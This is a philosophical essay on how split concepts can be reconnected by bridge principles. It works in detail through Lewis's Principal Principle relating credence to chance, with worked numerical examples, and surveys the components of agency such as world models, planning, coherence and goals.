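# Bridge principles for split concepts: from credence and chance to world models, planning, coherence and goals

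## Why concepts are split and what can connect the parts

Concept splitting means replacing one scientific concept with two or more distinct ones because no single definition serves every purpose scientists have for the original. Biologists have done this with "species", psychologists with "memory" and philosophers with "probability". After a split, it remains open whether we can learn anything about one part from facts about another. A bridge principle is a general statement of how one part of a split concept constrains another. Philosophers have worked on such principles for probability for decades, while researchers studying agency, roughly the capacity to act in pursuit of ends, have listed its parts and are still working out what connects them.

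Probability is the clearest case of a split concept. In 1945 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap pointed out that the word has two meanings. One is the degree of confirmation, which he wrote as *c(h, e)*. This is how strongly the evidence *e*, usually a report of observations, supports the hypothesis *h*, and its value is a matter of logic. The other is the long-run relative frequency of one property with respect to another, such as sixes among throws of a die, which is a matter of fact.

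Suppose someone throws a die 60 times and gets 15 sixes. How strongly that report confirms the hypothesis that the next throw will be a six depends only on the report, the hypothesis and the logical rule for comparing them. If the next thousand throws go differently, there will be a longer report to use, but the old one will still support the hypothesis exactly as much as it did. The long-run frequency of sixes, by contrast, is a fact about the die and the way people throw it, and it may well be one in six even though a quarter of the first 60 throws were sixes.

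Carnap used the distinction to argue that a dispute about probability was futile. John Maynard Keynes and Harold Jeffreys had defended a logical theory, Richard von Mises and Hans Reichenbach had defended a frequency theory, and each side thought the other was wrong about the same thing. Carnap thought the theories were about different things and supplemented each other. But dividing the concept does not settle how the two quantities are related. Someone who knows the long-run frequency of sixes presumably ought to expect a six to about that degree, though this does not follow from either definition.

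According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, David Lewis wrote in 1980 that Carnap was right to distinguish two concepts but had not chosen quite the right two. Lewis replaced degree of confirmation with credence, a person's degree of belief in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. His other concept was chance, the objective probability of an event, independent of what anyone believes. He connected the two with the Principal Principle, a rule for how belief should follow chance.

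### Keeping or dropping the old word

Carnap split the concept of probability in one step, and he still believed in exact definitions. Most concepts split more slowly, after repeated attempts to define them fail. Someone proposes a definition, others find counterexamples, and someone proposes a new one to deal with them. Eventually people notice that several of the failed definitions are useful. For example, a biologist can define a species as a population whose members breed with one another and have fertile young, or as a group with a common line of descent. The breeding definition doesn't work for organisms that reproduce asexually, but it picks out a process that has shaped many others, so biologists have reason to keep both definitions.

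We should expect concepts to split, because a word usually enters a field when people know only a small part of what the field will eventually have to explain. Researchers then find new phenomena that resemble the old ones without being quite the same, and they stretch the word to cover them until it is used for several purposes. For example, defining "life" in terms of evolution suits a laboratory where scientists can watch whether an artificial product evolves, but it suits the search for life on another planet much less well, because no probe will operate long enough to detect evolution.

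After a concept is split, pluralists keep the old word as the name of a family of concepts, while eliminativists drop it, either outright or in favour of modified terms such as "biospecies" and "ecospecies". Some philosophers have changed sides. Marc Ereshefsky wanted to remove "species" from biology in the 1990s, but by 2010 he thought the word was too entrenched in textbooks, field guides and laws for removal to be worth the trouble, provided biologists used it with care.

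Selective eliminativism is the compromise view that a word should be dropped from some debates and kept in others. The case for dropping it is stronger the more theoretical roles the word has in a debate and the more the conclusion depends on it. In materials science, for example, "hard" can mean difficult to scratch, dent, break or machine. An engineer does better to name the specific property when those differences matter, but can otherwise keep using "hard".

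The dispute over classical electrodynamics, the pre-quantum theory of charged particles and fields, gives some reason to doubt that defining terms is enough to stop people talking past each other. Mathias Frisch argued that the theory is inconsistent, and Gordon Belot and others denied it. The two sides meant almost the same thing by "classical electrodynamics", but the small difference made the theory inconsistent for Frisch and consistent for Belot. Frisch had explained how he was using the word "theory", but his critics still took him to be wrong about a theory slightly different from the one he meant.

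This is good advice for resolving verbal disputes. Its defenders go further and claim that dropping a word needlessly does little harm beyond some extra caution, which seems too strong. A shared name also leads people to expect that the things it covers are related. That expectation can be a misleading leftover from before the split, but sometimes a bridge principle supports it, as with inertial and gravitational mass, and then people who drop the name risk overlooking a real connection. Counting a word's uses is not enough to determine which is the case.

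Whether to split the concept of a "concept" is itself disputed. In 2005 the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that concepts, as psychologists study them, are not a natural kind, that is, they have too little in common for findings about some to carry over to the rest. A person's concept of a dog might be a summary of typical features, a store of remembered dogs, or a small theory of what makes something a dog. Piccinini and Scott (2006), in *Splitting Concepts*, criticised his argument and offered two of their own for a similar conclusion. Both rest on kinds of mental representation that the mind processes independently. In one argument, psychologists need the separate kinds to explain different sets of phenomena, and in the other, to explain how people respond to different kinds of category. Piccinini and Scott left it to future research to determine whether either argument is sound. Machery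 (2006), in *How to Split Concepts*, defended his original argument and found neither alternative promising.

The two sides disagreed about how to establish a split, and neither side's arguments supported a law connecting the resulting kinds. If the mind processes those kinds independently, a strict law would be surprising. A looser regularity might still hold, since someone who remembers many dogs may also have a better theory of them, but that would need its own evidence.

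### What a bridge principle is

A bridge principle connects the parts of a split concept. The philosopher Ernest Nagel's bridge laws instead connect the vocabularies of two theories, as when "temperature" in the theory of heat is linked to the average energy of molecules, so that one theory's laws can be derived from the other's. A bridge principle need not reduce one part to another. For example, credence remains a state of a person and chance a feature of the world, even if credence ought to follow chance.

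Such principles come in four forms, and what counts against a principle depends on its form.

The Principal Principle is a norm, and a norm concerns what people ought to believe or do. If someone violates a norm, the fault lies with that person, so a survey of how people behave cannot refute it. A critic has to describe a case in which following the norm would be unreasonable.

An empirical law describes what actually happens, and it could have been otherwise. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass is an example, and a good enough measurement could overturn it.

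A theorem follows from stated assumptions, so if the proof is sound, no experiment can refute it. But the assumptions may be false of the systems people care about, in which case the theorem is irrelevant to those systems. This is the main thing to check in theorems about whether a competent agent must have a world model.

A definition connects the parts of a concept by stipulating what a word means. If someone defines planning as search through a world model, then every planner has a world model by definition. This is harmless unless someone mistakes it for a discovery about planners.

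Three questions help in judging any particular case. The first is whether an investigator can identify each part without assuming the other. If the only way to find out what a woman wants is to assume that she knows the facts and acts sensibly on them, her wants, beliefs and actions will fit together whatever she does, and the fit is no evidence of a connection. The second question is what exceptions the principle has. A rule with exceptions can still be informative if its defenders can state them beforehand, but if they add a new one after every failure, the rule constrains nothing. The third question is what would show the principle to be false. For an empirical law, the answer should be a possible observation, and for a norm, it should be a case that makes the norm look unreasonable. For a theorem or a definition, the question is instead what would show that it does not apply or is not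 useful.

The four forms and three questions were made to compare the cases that follow and are not a standard classification from the literature.

### The components of agency

Four components of agency matter for these comparisons: world models, planning, coherence and goal-directedness. A thermostat, a chess program and a person have them to very different degrees.

A world model is information in an agent that predicts how its environment changes under its actions. A state representation only records how things currently stand. A simple thermostat has a state representation, because its sensor registers that the room is at 18 degrees, but nothing in it predicts what the room will be like if the heating comes on. A chess program has both, because it stores the current position and the rules that determine which position follows from each move. A person also has both when they know where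 the kettle is and what will happen after they switch it on.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards, describe an environment by its state transition function, *P(s′ | s, a)*. This is the probability that state *s′* comes next if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. A state representation is information about *s*, while a world model is information about the whole function, or enough of it to be useful. Someone who finds the current board position inside a chess-playing network has therefore found a state representation, but has not shown whether the network also contains predictions of what each move would do.

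Planning is choosing actions by working out what different sequences of actions would lead to. The thermostat doesn't plan, because it follows one fixed rule, which is to heat when the temperature falls below the setting. A conventional chess program plans by trying out a move, the possible replies and its own answers to those, then comparing the resulting positions. People plan when they book a train early enough to catch a flight, though much of what they do in a day is habit.

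Coherence is consistency among an agent's preferences or choices, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If a chess program gives every position a single fixed score, its ranking of positions cannot be circular, because numbers have a fixed order. People's preferences can easily be circular. Someone might prefer a well-paid job to an interesting one, the interesting one to one near home, and the one near home to the well-paid one, depending on which pair they are comparing. The thermostat is trivially coherent because it has only one thing to be consistent about.

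Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of an outcome explains behaviour, and it is distinct from achieving that outcome. A student who works hard for an examination and fails was still trying to pass, and a chess program that loses to a stronger one was still playing to win. A thermostat is a borderline case. It returns the room to its set temperature after someone opens a window, which looks a little like pursuit, but a description of its switch predicts everything it does just as well.

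Published lists of the components of agency divide it differently. One informal list, which its proponents use to think about how people might assemble AI systems from separate parts, has four entries: goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation, and the capacity to plan. For someone making tea, these are wanting a cup, having working hands and legs, knowing where the kettle is, and deciding to go downstairs and put it on. Different parties can provide the components, as when a doctor plans and acts for a patient in a coma whose wishes supply the goal. The proponents ask whether some of the components are naturally hard to separate, but leave the question open. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). He does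 state one relation between them, which is that a system must have at least minimal goal-directedness to score above zero on any of the others. The other four are conceptually independent of one another, so a system could in principle score high on any combination of them and low on the rest.

By the yardstick above, that one relation is a definition. Dung raises a counterexample, a robot that picks its movements at random. It needs no one to start it or to help it affect its surroundings, so it might seem autonomous and efficacious without having any goal. He answers that its behaviour would have no systematic purpose, and that real independence arguably requires goals of one's own. This is a reasonable way to use the word "autonomy", but no experiment on robots could have counted against it. He also expects high degrees of planning to go with general intelligence. That claim is empirical,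 but it connects planning to something outside his list.

Even after a concept is split, people may use the name of a part in different senses. Dung holds that a system has a minimal capacity for planning if it has learned to value an outcome for what it makes possible later. He argues that reinforcement learning systems qualify because they are trained to increase their total reward over time, not just the reward from the next step. Many of these systems choose actions without first working through a sequence of future ones, so they do not plan under the narrower definition given here. Two people using these different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about such a system and still disagree about whether it plans.

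Some writers doubt that agency is a unified thing. *Agency is not a natural kind*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that agency is a useful construct built from other phenomena, including self-modelling, information processing and the maintenance of a boundary between a system and its surroundings. One commenter added that something can be an agent in one sense but not in another. Another replied that, on a looser notion of natural kind, agency is as good a candidate as various other concepts in biology. None of them proposed a law connecting the phenomena.

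No one appears to have proposed an agency counterpart of the Principal Principle under that description, either. The nearest thing is much older than these lists. In 1982 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. This connects goals, choice and knowledge of what actions do in a single general statement. Unlike Lewis's principle, it describes what agents do, and Newell meant it to be used for prediction. An observer lists a system's goals, knowledge and available actions, treats the system as if it were rational, and works out what it will do.

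Newell's principle is hard to test independently. Suppose a chess program fails to play a winning move. An observer could conclude that the principle is false, but could just as easily conclude that the program did not know the move would win or had some other goal. The second kind of explanation is always available as long as the observer uses the principle to infer knowledge and goals from behaviour. Karl Popper, who used a principle of the same name in his philosophy of social science, called his version nearly empty, strictly speaking false, and still very useful. Newell's version would be a testable bridge principle only if researchers could determine a system's knowledge and goals by separate means and then check whether its actions follow from them.

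## Lewis's Principal Principle: how belief should follow chance

The Principal Principle is, roughly, that someone who knows an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and has no news of the outcome, should be 30 per cent confident that it will happen. Lewis (1980) turned this into an exact rule in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* and worked out its consequences.

In 1966, David Miller had already discussed a simpler rule, that a person's credence in a proposition, given that its chance is *x*, should be *x*. Vranas (2002), in *Have Your Cake and Eat It Too*, illustrates it with a defective crystal ball that shows only the chances of future events, not the events themselves. If the ball gives an 80 per cent chance of a stock market crash next week, its owner should be 80 per cent confident of a crash and plan accordingly. Miller's rule doesn't cover how the owner should use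 everything else she knows, so Lewis added a clause for that.

### The rule and its symbols

Lewis's version is:

*C(A | XE) = x*

*A* is any proposition, such as that a coin will land heads at noon, and *x* is a number from 0 to 1. *X* is the proposition that the chance of *A*, at some time *t*, equals *x*. *E* is any evidence that is compatible with *X* and admissible at *t*, which roughly means that it contains no news of the outcome. The bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the credence in *A*, supposing that *X* and *E* are both true.

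*C* is a reasonable initial credence function. It gives the credence that an imaginary person with no evidence would have in each proposition. Lewis called such a person a superbaby, according to *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017). Real people have evidence, but their credences can still come from an initial function by conditionalising. After learning *E*, a person's credence in *A* becomes her earlier credence in *A* given *E*. Lewis counts an initial function as reasonable if it would lead to reasonable beliefs whatever the evidence. A reasonable initial function has to obey the laws of probability, and it can't give zero to anything possible, since no amount of evidence could then raise that credence.

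The rule includes a time because chances change. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42 per cent at the start, fall to 26 per cent by 11:30 after some bad turns, and rise to 78 per cent by 11:45. If she arrives at 11:49, the chance is 100 per cent from then on.

*x* must also stand for a particular number. If we replaced it with the phrase "the chance of *A*", *X* would be the proposition that the chance of *A* equals the chance of *A*. Everybody knows that, so the rule would require everybody's credence in *A* to equal the true chance, even if they had never seen the coin. Miller's paradox rests on this fallacy. Lewis's rule is about what to believe given a hypothesis about the chance, and people can be wrong about which hypothesis is true.

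They can also be unsure. Lewis gives the example of someone whose credence is 27 per cent that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, 22 per cent that it is 35 per cent, and 51 per cent that it is 80 per cent. Her credence in heads should be the average of the three chances, weighted by how strongly she believes in each:

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62

### Admissible evidence

Suppose a woman is certain that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads at noon. She also knows that its weight is off-centre, that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that copies of it land heads about 90 per cent of the time. Lewis holds that if she remains certain of the 50 per cent chance despite this evidence, she should still be 50 per cent confident of heads.

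This looks odd, because anyone with that evidence ought to doubt that the coin is fair. Lewis grants that she may be unreasonable to stay certain, but thinks we can still ask what she should expect of the toss if she does. He compares this to a moral code that forbids robbery but also requires people who rob anyway to rob only the rich. The record of past tosses is admissible because it bears on the next toss only by bearing on the chance. Once she is certain of the chance, the record should not affect what she expects of the next toss.

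Now suppose that in the afternoon a witness who is right 95 per cent of the time reports that the coin landed heads. The woman still thinks the chance just before noon was 50 per cent, but her credence in heads should be 95 per cent. The report is inadmissible because it bears on the outcome directly, without changing her view of the chance.

The principle needs some distinction between admissible and inadmissible evidence. If no evidence were admissible, the principle would apply only to people who knew nothing beyond the chance. If all evidence were admissible, it would lead to a contradiction, because *E* could be the proposition that the coin landed heads. The credence in heads given that proposition is 1, but the principle would put it at 0.5.

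Lewis wrote that he had "no definition of admissibility to offer", but he named two kinds of evidence that are generally admissible. One is history, meaning any facts about what happened up to time *t*, including the structure of the coin and the results of earlier tosses. The other is information about how chance depends on history, such as that any coin with a certain structure would be fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness*, it is now standard to assume that both are admissible. News about later chances generally isn't. If the woman in the labyrinth learns at 11:00 that her chance will be down to 26 per cent by 11:30, she has learned that she is about to take some bad turns. Even history could in principle be inadmissible, because a time traveller who has seen the noon toss might already have told someone about it.

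As Vranas notes, if we define admissible evidence as whatever leaves the right credence equal to the chance, the principle follows from the definition, but we still haven't learned which evidence qualifies. *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* raises a similar worry, that the principle reduces to advice to follow chance except when something overrides it. It proposes a physical criterion, under which information overrides the chances only if nobody could derive it from events that could have affected them by now, using the laws of motion and a standard statistical assumption about how things started out. This makes an ordinary weather forecast admissible, but not a message from the future.

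Meacham (2010), in *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, argues that much of the confusion about admissibility arises because some philosophers misstate the rule, replacing the initial credence function with a person's current credences. Suppose a woman has just watched a fair coin land heads. Her credence in heads is 1, and it stays at 1 when she supposes that the chance beforehand was 0.5, but the altered rule requires 0.5. The admissibility clause doesn't prevent this, because what she saw is already built into her credences and is no longer part of *E*. Under the 1980 rule she has to include it in *E*, and the clause then excludes it as inadmissible. Lewis himself used the faulty version in a 1994 paper.

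Meacham shows that the original rule would be consistent even without the admissibility clause, because it would then apply only to someone whose entire evidence was the chance of *A*. People who begin with the faulty version tend to think the clause is there to prevent contradictions like this one, but without it the original rule would be too weak. To simplify Meacham's example, suppose that every fair coin is either silver or copper and that someone thinks the two equally likely. She could be certain that fair silver coins land tails and fair copper ones land heads. Her credence in heads, given only that a coin is fair, would average out at 0.5, so she would comply with the shortened rule. If she then learned that the coin was silver, she would become certain of tails. With the clause restored, the metal is admissible evidence, so her credence in heads has to be 0.5 for each kind of coin.

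Other philosophers have altered Lewis's rule so that a person's credence now should match the chance now. Meacham's counterexample is a coin toss in 1900. Someone alive today knows that the chance of heads just before the toss was 0.5 and knows nothing about the result, so her credence in heads should be 0.5. But because the toss is over, the chance of heads today is either 0 or 1, and she doesn't know which, so the altered rule gives her no guidance. She also couldn't have followed it in 1900, because she hadn't been born. Lewis's rule gives the right answer because it doesn't tie the credence to a particular time.

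Meacham also supplies the missing definition of admissible evidence, which starts by grouping possible worlds that share the same entire history up to time *t* and the same complete theory of how chance depends on history. Evidence is admissible if, for every group in which the chance of *A* is *x*, it is true in either all of the group's worlds or none of them. The results of earlier tosses are admissible because all the worlds in a group have the same past. The witness's report is inadmissible because two worlds with the same past can differ over whether anyone makes that report in the afternoon.

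Lewis already had what he needed for this definition. His paper contains a second formulation, which has no admissibility clause and which he treated as practically equivalent. On this formulation, the credence in *A*, given the complete history up to *t* and the complete theory of chance, should equal the chance of *A* at *t*. On Meacham's reading, Lewis held back from the definition partly because "history up to a time" makes no clear sense if time can loop back on itself, and partly because, on some accounts of chance, information about chances reveals something about the future. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* still reports no agreement on what admissible evidence should be. For ordinary coins and atoms, though, people can say beforehand which evidence the principle excludes, so the principle is not empty.

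### Learning about chance from frequencies

People can't observe a coin's chance of landing heads, but they can count how often it does. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the frequency of heads will usually differ from the chance, because the probability of getting exactly five heads is only about 25 per cent. The Principal Principle explains how the frequency can still be evidence about the chance.

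Suppose a woman is sure that a coin's chance of heads is the same on every toss, regardless of earlier results, and that it is either 0.5 or 0.8. She gives each hypothesis a credence of one half. Then she tosses the coin ten times and gets eight heads.

She first works out how likely eight heads would be under each hypothesis. Eight heads and two tails can occur in 45 different orders. If the chance of heads on each toss is 0.5, the chance of eight heads is 45 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.044. If the chance of heads on each toss is 0.8, the chance of eight heads is 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.302.

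These numbers are chances, and to revise her beliefs she needs credences. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, uses her credence in the evidence given each hypothesis, which statisticians call a likelihood. The Principal Principle requires her credence in eight heads, given that the chance of heads is 0.8, to equal the chance of eight heads under that hypothesis, and likewise for 0.5. She can therefore use 0.302 and 0.044 as her likelihoods.

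She then multiplies each likelihood by her earlier credence in the hypothesis, and divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

| Chance of heads | Credence before | Likelihood of 8 heads in 10 | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.302 | 0.151 | 0.87 |

She needs the principle again to set her credence that the eleventh toss will land heads. The first ten tosses are admissible evidence, so her credence in heads given either hypothesis should still equal the chance under that hypothesis. Weighting the two chances by her new credences in the hypotheses gives 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.76. The same calculation would have given 0.65 before the experiment.

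The laws of probability alone would not have led her to that conclusion. She could swap the two likelihoods without breaking any of those laws, and eight heads would then leave her 87 per cent confident that the coin was fair. *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance* (Loewer 2004) accordingly describes the principle as what lets us find out about chances at all.

Schwarz, in *From Chance to Credence*, rearranges the calculation to make the reasoning easier to see. An outcome supports a theory to the extent that its chance under the theory exceeds one's prior credence in the outcome. The woman's overall credence in exactly eight heads was about 0.173, the sum of the two products in the table. Under the hypothesis of 0.8, that result had a chance of 0.302, about 1.75 times as high, so her credence in the hypothesis rises by the same factor, from 0.5 to 0.87.

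The principle doesn't determine her starting credences in the two hypotheses. If her credence in the 0.8 hypothesis had been only 0.1, eight heads in ten tosses would have raised it to 0.43. Two people who follow the principle and see the same tosses can therefore disagree for a while. They will usually agree in the end, because they share the same likelihoods, which soon outweigh their starting credences. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, someone who began with equal credences would give the fair hypothesis less than one chance in 200 million, and someone who began with 0.1 in the 0.8 hypothesis would also be almost certain of it. The only exception is someone who gave that hypothesis zero credence at the start, since no number of heads could raise it.

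### What chance and credence each gain

The principle gives chance a role in belief and, through belief, in action. Lewis thought there was no great puzzle about why credence guides action, because part of having a credence is tending to act on it. If a man leaves his umbrella at home and refuses to bet on rain even at good odds, he is probably not 90 per cent confident that it will rain. Chance is not tied to action in this way, but if credence should follow beliefs about chance, those beliefs should guide action too. Suppose the woman with the coin can win £10 if the next toss lands heads. If she cares only about the average payoff, the bet was worth £6.50 to her before her experiment and is worth about £7.60 afterwards.

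Without the principle, a person's credences need only be consistent with one another. She could know that an atom has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within a year and still be 99 per cent confident that it will, so long as she was 1 per cent confident that it won't. The principle makes this a mistake by giving credence a standard outside itself. Chance acts as what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an expert function, whose values a reasonable person adopts when she knows them, as she might adopt a good forecaster's probability of rain.

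A person can comply with the principle while being wrong about the chance. Someone who firmly believes that a coin is fair, and is 50 per cent confident of heads, complies even if the true chance of heads is 0.8. The true chance affects what she ought to believe only through evidence about it, such as a long run of heads.

Credence is opaque, which means that how confident someone is of a thing can depend on how they describe it. Suppose people agree to call the winner of a fair hundred-ticket lottery "Lucky". They can be certain that Lucky will win, though the person who wins had only a 1 per cent chance of winning. Anna Mahtani argues that opacity creates a problem for the Principal Principle and proposes a revised version. Bradley, in *The Principal Principle and the contingent a priori*, defends her version against the charge that it is trivial, but denies that opacity threatens the role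 of chance as a guide to credence.

None of this explains why belief should follow chance. Masterton (2013), in *Understanding Admissibility*, quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who thought the fundamental question about objective chance was why and how it should constrain rational expectation. Van Fraassen took Miller's principle and its generalisations to answer the "how", and Masterton adds that Lewis's rule could be one of them. The "why" is harder to answer. Loewer compares it to a puzzle about ethics, where it can seem strange that a fact could be part of the causal order and also determine what people ought to value. Some philosophers hold that chance is a propensity, a basic tendency of a thing to behave in a certain way. Schwarz asks why seeing an event occur should then support a theory that gave it a strong propensity over one that gave it a weak one. A defender can reply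 that this is just what "strong" means, but that reply assumes the connection instead of explaining it.

### Is this all we know about chance?

Lewis called his principle "principal" because he thought it captured everything we know about chance. The best support for this is how much follows from it. If a coin must land heads or tails, the chances of the two must add up to 1, because each chance equals a reasonable person's credence given the same history and theory of chance, and those credences add up to 1. It also follows that past events now have a chance of either 0 or 1. If a coin landed heads this morning, that result is now history and therefore admissible. Credence in heads given that result is 1, so the present chance that it landed heads must be 1. The principle also implies that over many independent tosses of the same coin, the chance is high that the frequency of heads will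 be close to the chance of heads, though it can differ.

In 1980 Lewis used the principle mainly to test accounts of chance, which have to be compatible with it. He doubted that it defined chance, because it refers to reasonable initial credences and to complete theories of chance, and he thought we probably couldn't understand either without already understanding chance. This affects whether an investigator can identify credence and chance separately. Physicists can estimate an atom's chance of decaying without asking what anyone believes, and psychologists can estimate a person's credences from her choices. Specifying what makes credences reasonable without mentioning chance is harder, because Lewis found the obvious requirements, such as obeying the laws of probability and being able to learn from experience, too weak.

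By 1994 Lewis was treating the principle as close to a definition of chance, so that a feature of the world deserves the name "chance" to the extent that it plays the role the principle describes. He concluded that nothing plays the role perfectly, because the principle seemed to conflict with his view that chances depend entirely on what happens over the whole history of the world. But he thought something could come close enough to deserve the name.

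Arntzenius and Hall (2003), in *On what we know about chance*, argued that this is backwards. They showed that even on Lewis's own view of the world, there must be functions that perfectly fill the role he gave to chance. But these functions behave too strangely to count as chances. They concluded that our understanding of chance draws on much more than its connection with credence.

A simpler case shows more clearly how something could fit the role without being chance. Schwarz describes, for a different purpose, a theory that assigns 1 to everything that happens and 0 to everything that doesn't. Given that the theory assigns 1 to heads, the coin lands heads, so anyone's credence in heads should be 1, and by the same reasoning it should be 0 given that the theory assigns 0. No further evidence compatible with the assignment can change these credences, so the assignment obeys Lewis's rule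 even without the admissibility clause. Yet nobody would call these numbers chances, because they give an ordinary coin that is about to land heads no chance of landing tails, just like a coin with two heads.

We reject these numbers because we expect other things of chance. Two identical coins tossed in identical conditions should have the same chance of heads, even if one lands heads and the other tails. Loewer adds that chances appear in physical laws and help explain the events they are chances of, and that causes often work by raising the chance of their effects. Lewis's defenders could add these expectations as further requirements. Anything would still have to satisfy the principle to count as chance, but the principle would no longer capture all we know about chance.

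## Where the Principal Principle breaks, and its repair

Lewis's rule for belief seems to conflict with his own view of chance. He held a Humean account, named after David Hume, who denied that there are necessary connections between separate events. On this account, the world consists of particular local facts, and everything else about it depends on how they are arranged. Vranas (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, explains the idea with Lewis's comparison to a picture made of dots. Two such pictures can't differ in symmetry without differing in at least one dot. Likewise, two worlds like ours can't differ in their chances without differing somewhere in what happens.

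The simplest Humean account identifies chance with frequency. A coin's chance of heads is the proportion of all its tosses, past and future, that land heads. On Lewis's more complicated account, the laws of nature are the summary of the world's whole history that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit to events, and the chances are the probabilities those laws assign. On both accounts, today's chances depend partly on what happens tomorrow.

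It follows that some possible futures would make today's chances different from what they are. Lewis's example is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. There is a tiny chance that many more tritium atoms will come into existence than have existed so far, and that all of them will decay much faster than tritium's half-life suggests. The best summary of that history would probably give tritium a shorter half-life, so the present chances would differ from what we supposed. Philosophers call this an undermining future. Lewis thought that if it came about, the chances would have been different all along, so the past would not have changed.

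People who think of chance as a propensity don't have this problem, because on their view a fair coin could land heads every time and still be fair. *The New Principle* (2006), a set of seminar notes, describes a world whose entire history is one sequence of 100 coin tosses. That history seems compatible with a chance of heads of either 1/2 or 1/3. A Humean has to deny this, because on the Humean view two worlds with the same tosses must have the same chances.

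### A coin with two tosses

Suppose there is only ever one coin, and people toss it only twice. Its chance of heads is by definition the overall frequency of heads, so the chance can only be 0, 1/2 or 1.

A woman wonders what to expect if the coin's chance of heads is 1/2. The tosses are independent, so the chance of two heads would be 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. By the Principal Principle, her credence in two heads, given that the chance of heads is 1/2, should be 1/4. But two heads would make the frequency of heads 1, so the chance of heads would also be 1. That contradicts a chance of 1/2, so the same credence should be 0.

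She can't escape the conflict by calling the hypothesis about the chance inadmissible. The hypothesis does contain information about the future, because it rules out two heads, but on a Humean account nearly every hypothesis about chance contains such information. If that made them inadmissible, the principle would almost never apply. Lewis at first regarded the conflict as an argument against Humean accounts of chance, although he wanted to defend one.

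### The New Principle

In 1994 Ned Hall and Michael Thau proposed a repair, which Lewis accepted in the same year. The New Principle is:

*C(A | HT) = ch(A | T)*

Lewis's second formulation of the old principle has the same left-hand side as the New Principle, where *H* is the history of the world up to now and *T* is the complete theory of chance. Its right-hand side is *ch(A)*, the present chance of *A*. The New Principle replaces this with the chance of *A* conditional on *T*, which is the chance that *A* and *T* are both true divided by the chance that *T* is true.

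The theory that the chance of heads is 1/2 is true if the woman's coin lands heads once and tails once, in either order. Before any tosses, each order has a chance of 1/4, so the theory has a chance of 1/2. The coin can't land heads twice if the theory is true, so the chance of two heads given the theory is 0 divided by 1/2, which is 0. The chance of heads followed by tails given the theory is 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is 1/2.

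| History | Frequency of heads | Credence given a chance of 1/2, old principle | Credence given a chance of 1/2, New Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Tails, heads | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Tails, tails | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The difference shrinks quickly as history gets longer. If there were 100 tosses and the chance of heads were 1/2, exactly 50 would land heads. The New Principle would then give a credence of 50/100 × 49/99, or about 0.247, that the first two tosses land heads, while the old principle gives 0.25. With a million tosses, the difference would be less than one in a million. This is why Lewis could call the old principle a very good approximation.

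Schwarz, in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, justifies the repair by comparing chance to an expert. A man who has looked out of the window and seen rain should adopt the opinion a forecaster would have if she knew what he knows, not the opinion she has without looking. Likewise, a person should match her credence to the chance conditional on all her evidence and, when she supposes that a theory of chance is true, on that theory as well. In this form the principle doesn't need an admissibility clause. If a reliable witness reports that a coin landed heads, the chance of heads given the report is already high, and the person's credence can follow it.

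Conditioning on the theory makes a difference only if the theory gives itself a chance of less than 1. Philosophers call such a theory modest. In the example, the theory that the chance is 1/2 is modest because it gives itself a chance of 1/2.

Real theories of chance may not assign a chance to themselves. Quantum mechanics, for example, gives probabilities for the results of measurements, but usually not for the entire history of the world. *The Principal Principle and Theories of Chance* lists several puzzling consequences of the New Principle, including an apparent need for theories of chance to have chances themselves. The seminar notes raise the further worry that "chance" is a vague word. In some worlds it will be unclear which chances best summarise events, and therefore which initial credences are reasonable. Gordon Belot argues that it is much harder than one might expect to reduce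 chance to patterns of events while avoiding difficulties of this general sort.

### Attempts to keep the old principle

Vranas argues that Lewis never had to give up the old principle. Lewis claimed only that the arrangement of local facts fixes the chances among worlds like ours. He allowed that some worlds with alien properties could share all their local facts yet differ in their chances. So an undermining future is incompatible with the present chances in worlds like ours, but the two could occur together in some stranger world. Their combination is therefore false but not impossible, and a person may give positive credence to something false. Lewis and most of the others who had endorsed his argument in print granted that it had this gap, but most of them thought they could easily fill it.

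One way to fill it is to add the premise that the actual world is a world like ours, which people arguably know without investigating anything. The undermining future, the present chances and this premise can't all hold. Since everyone should be certain of the premise, it seems they should give zero credence to the other two holding together. Vranas replies that this reasoning proves far too much. Suppose the premise is instead that the actual world is our world. In our world Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, so his victory is incompatible with the premise. We also know this premise without investigating anything, so by the same reasoning we should all have ruled out his victory before learning any history.

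This is a good defence of Lewis's view as he stated it, but it doesn't help someone who identifies chance with frequency in every possible world. On that view, two heads and a chance of 1/2 are impossible together. Vranas thinks Humeans have no good reason to hold it. A world could have the same local facts as ours and also contain something with no location that decays at random, and it would then presumably have chances that ours lacks.

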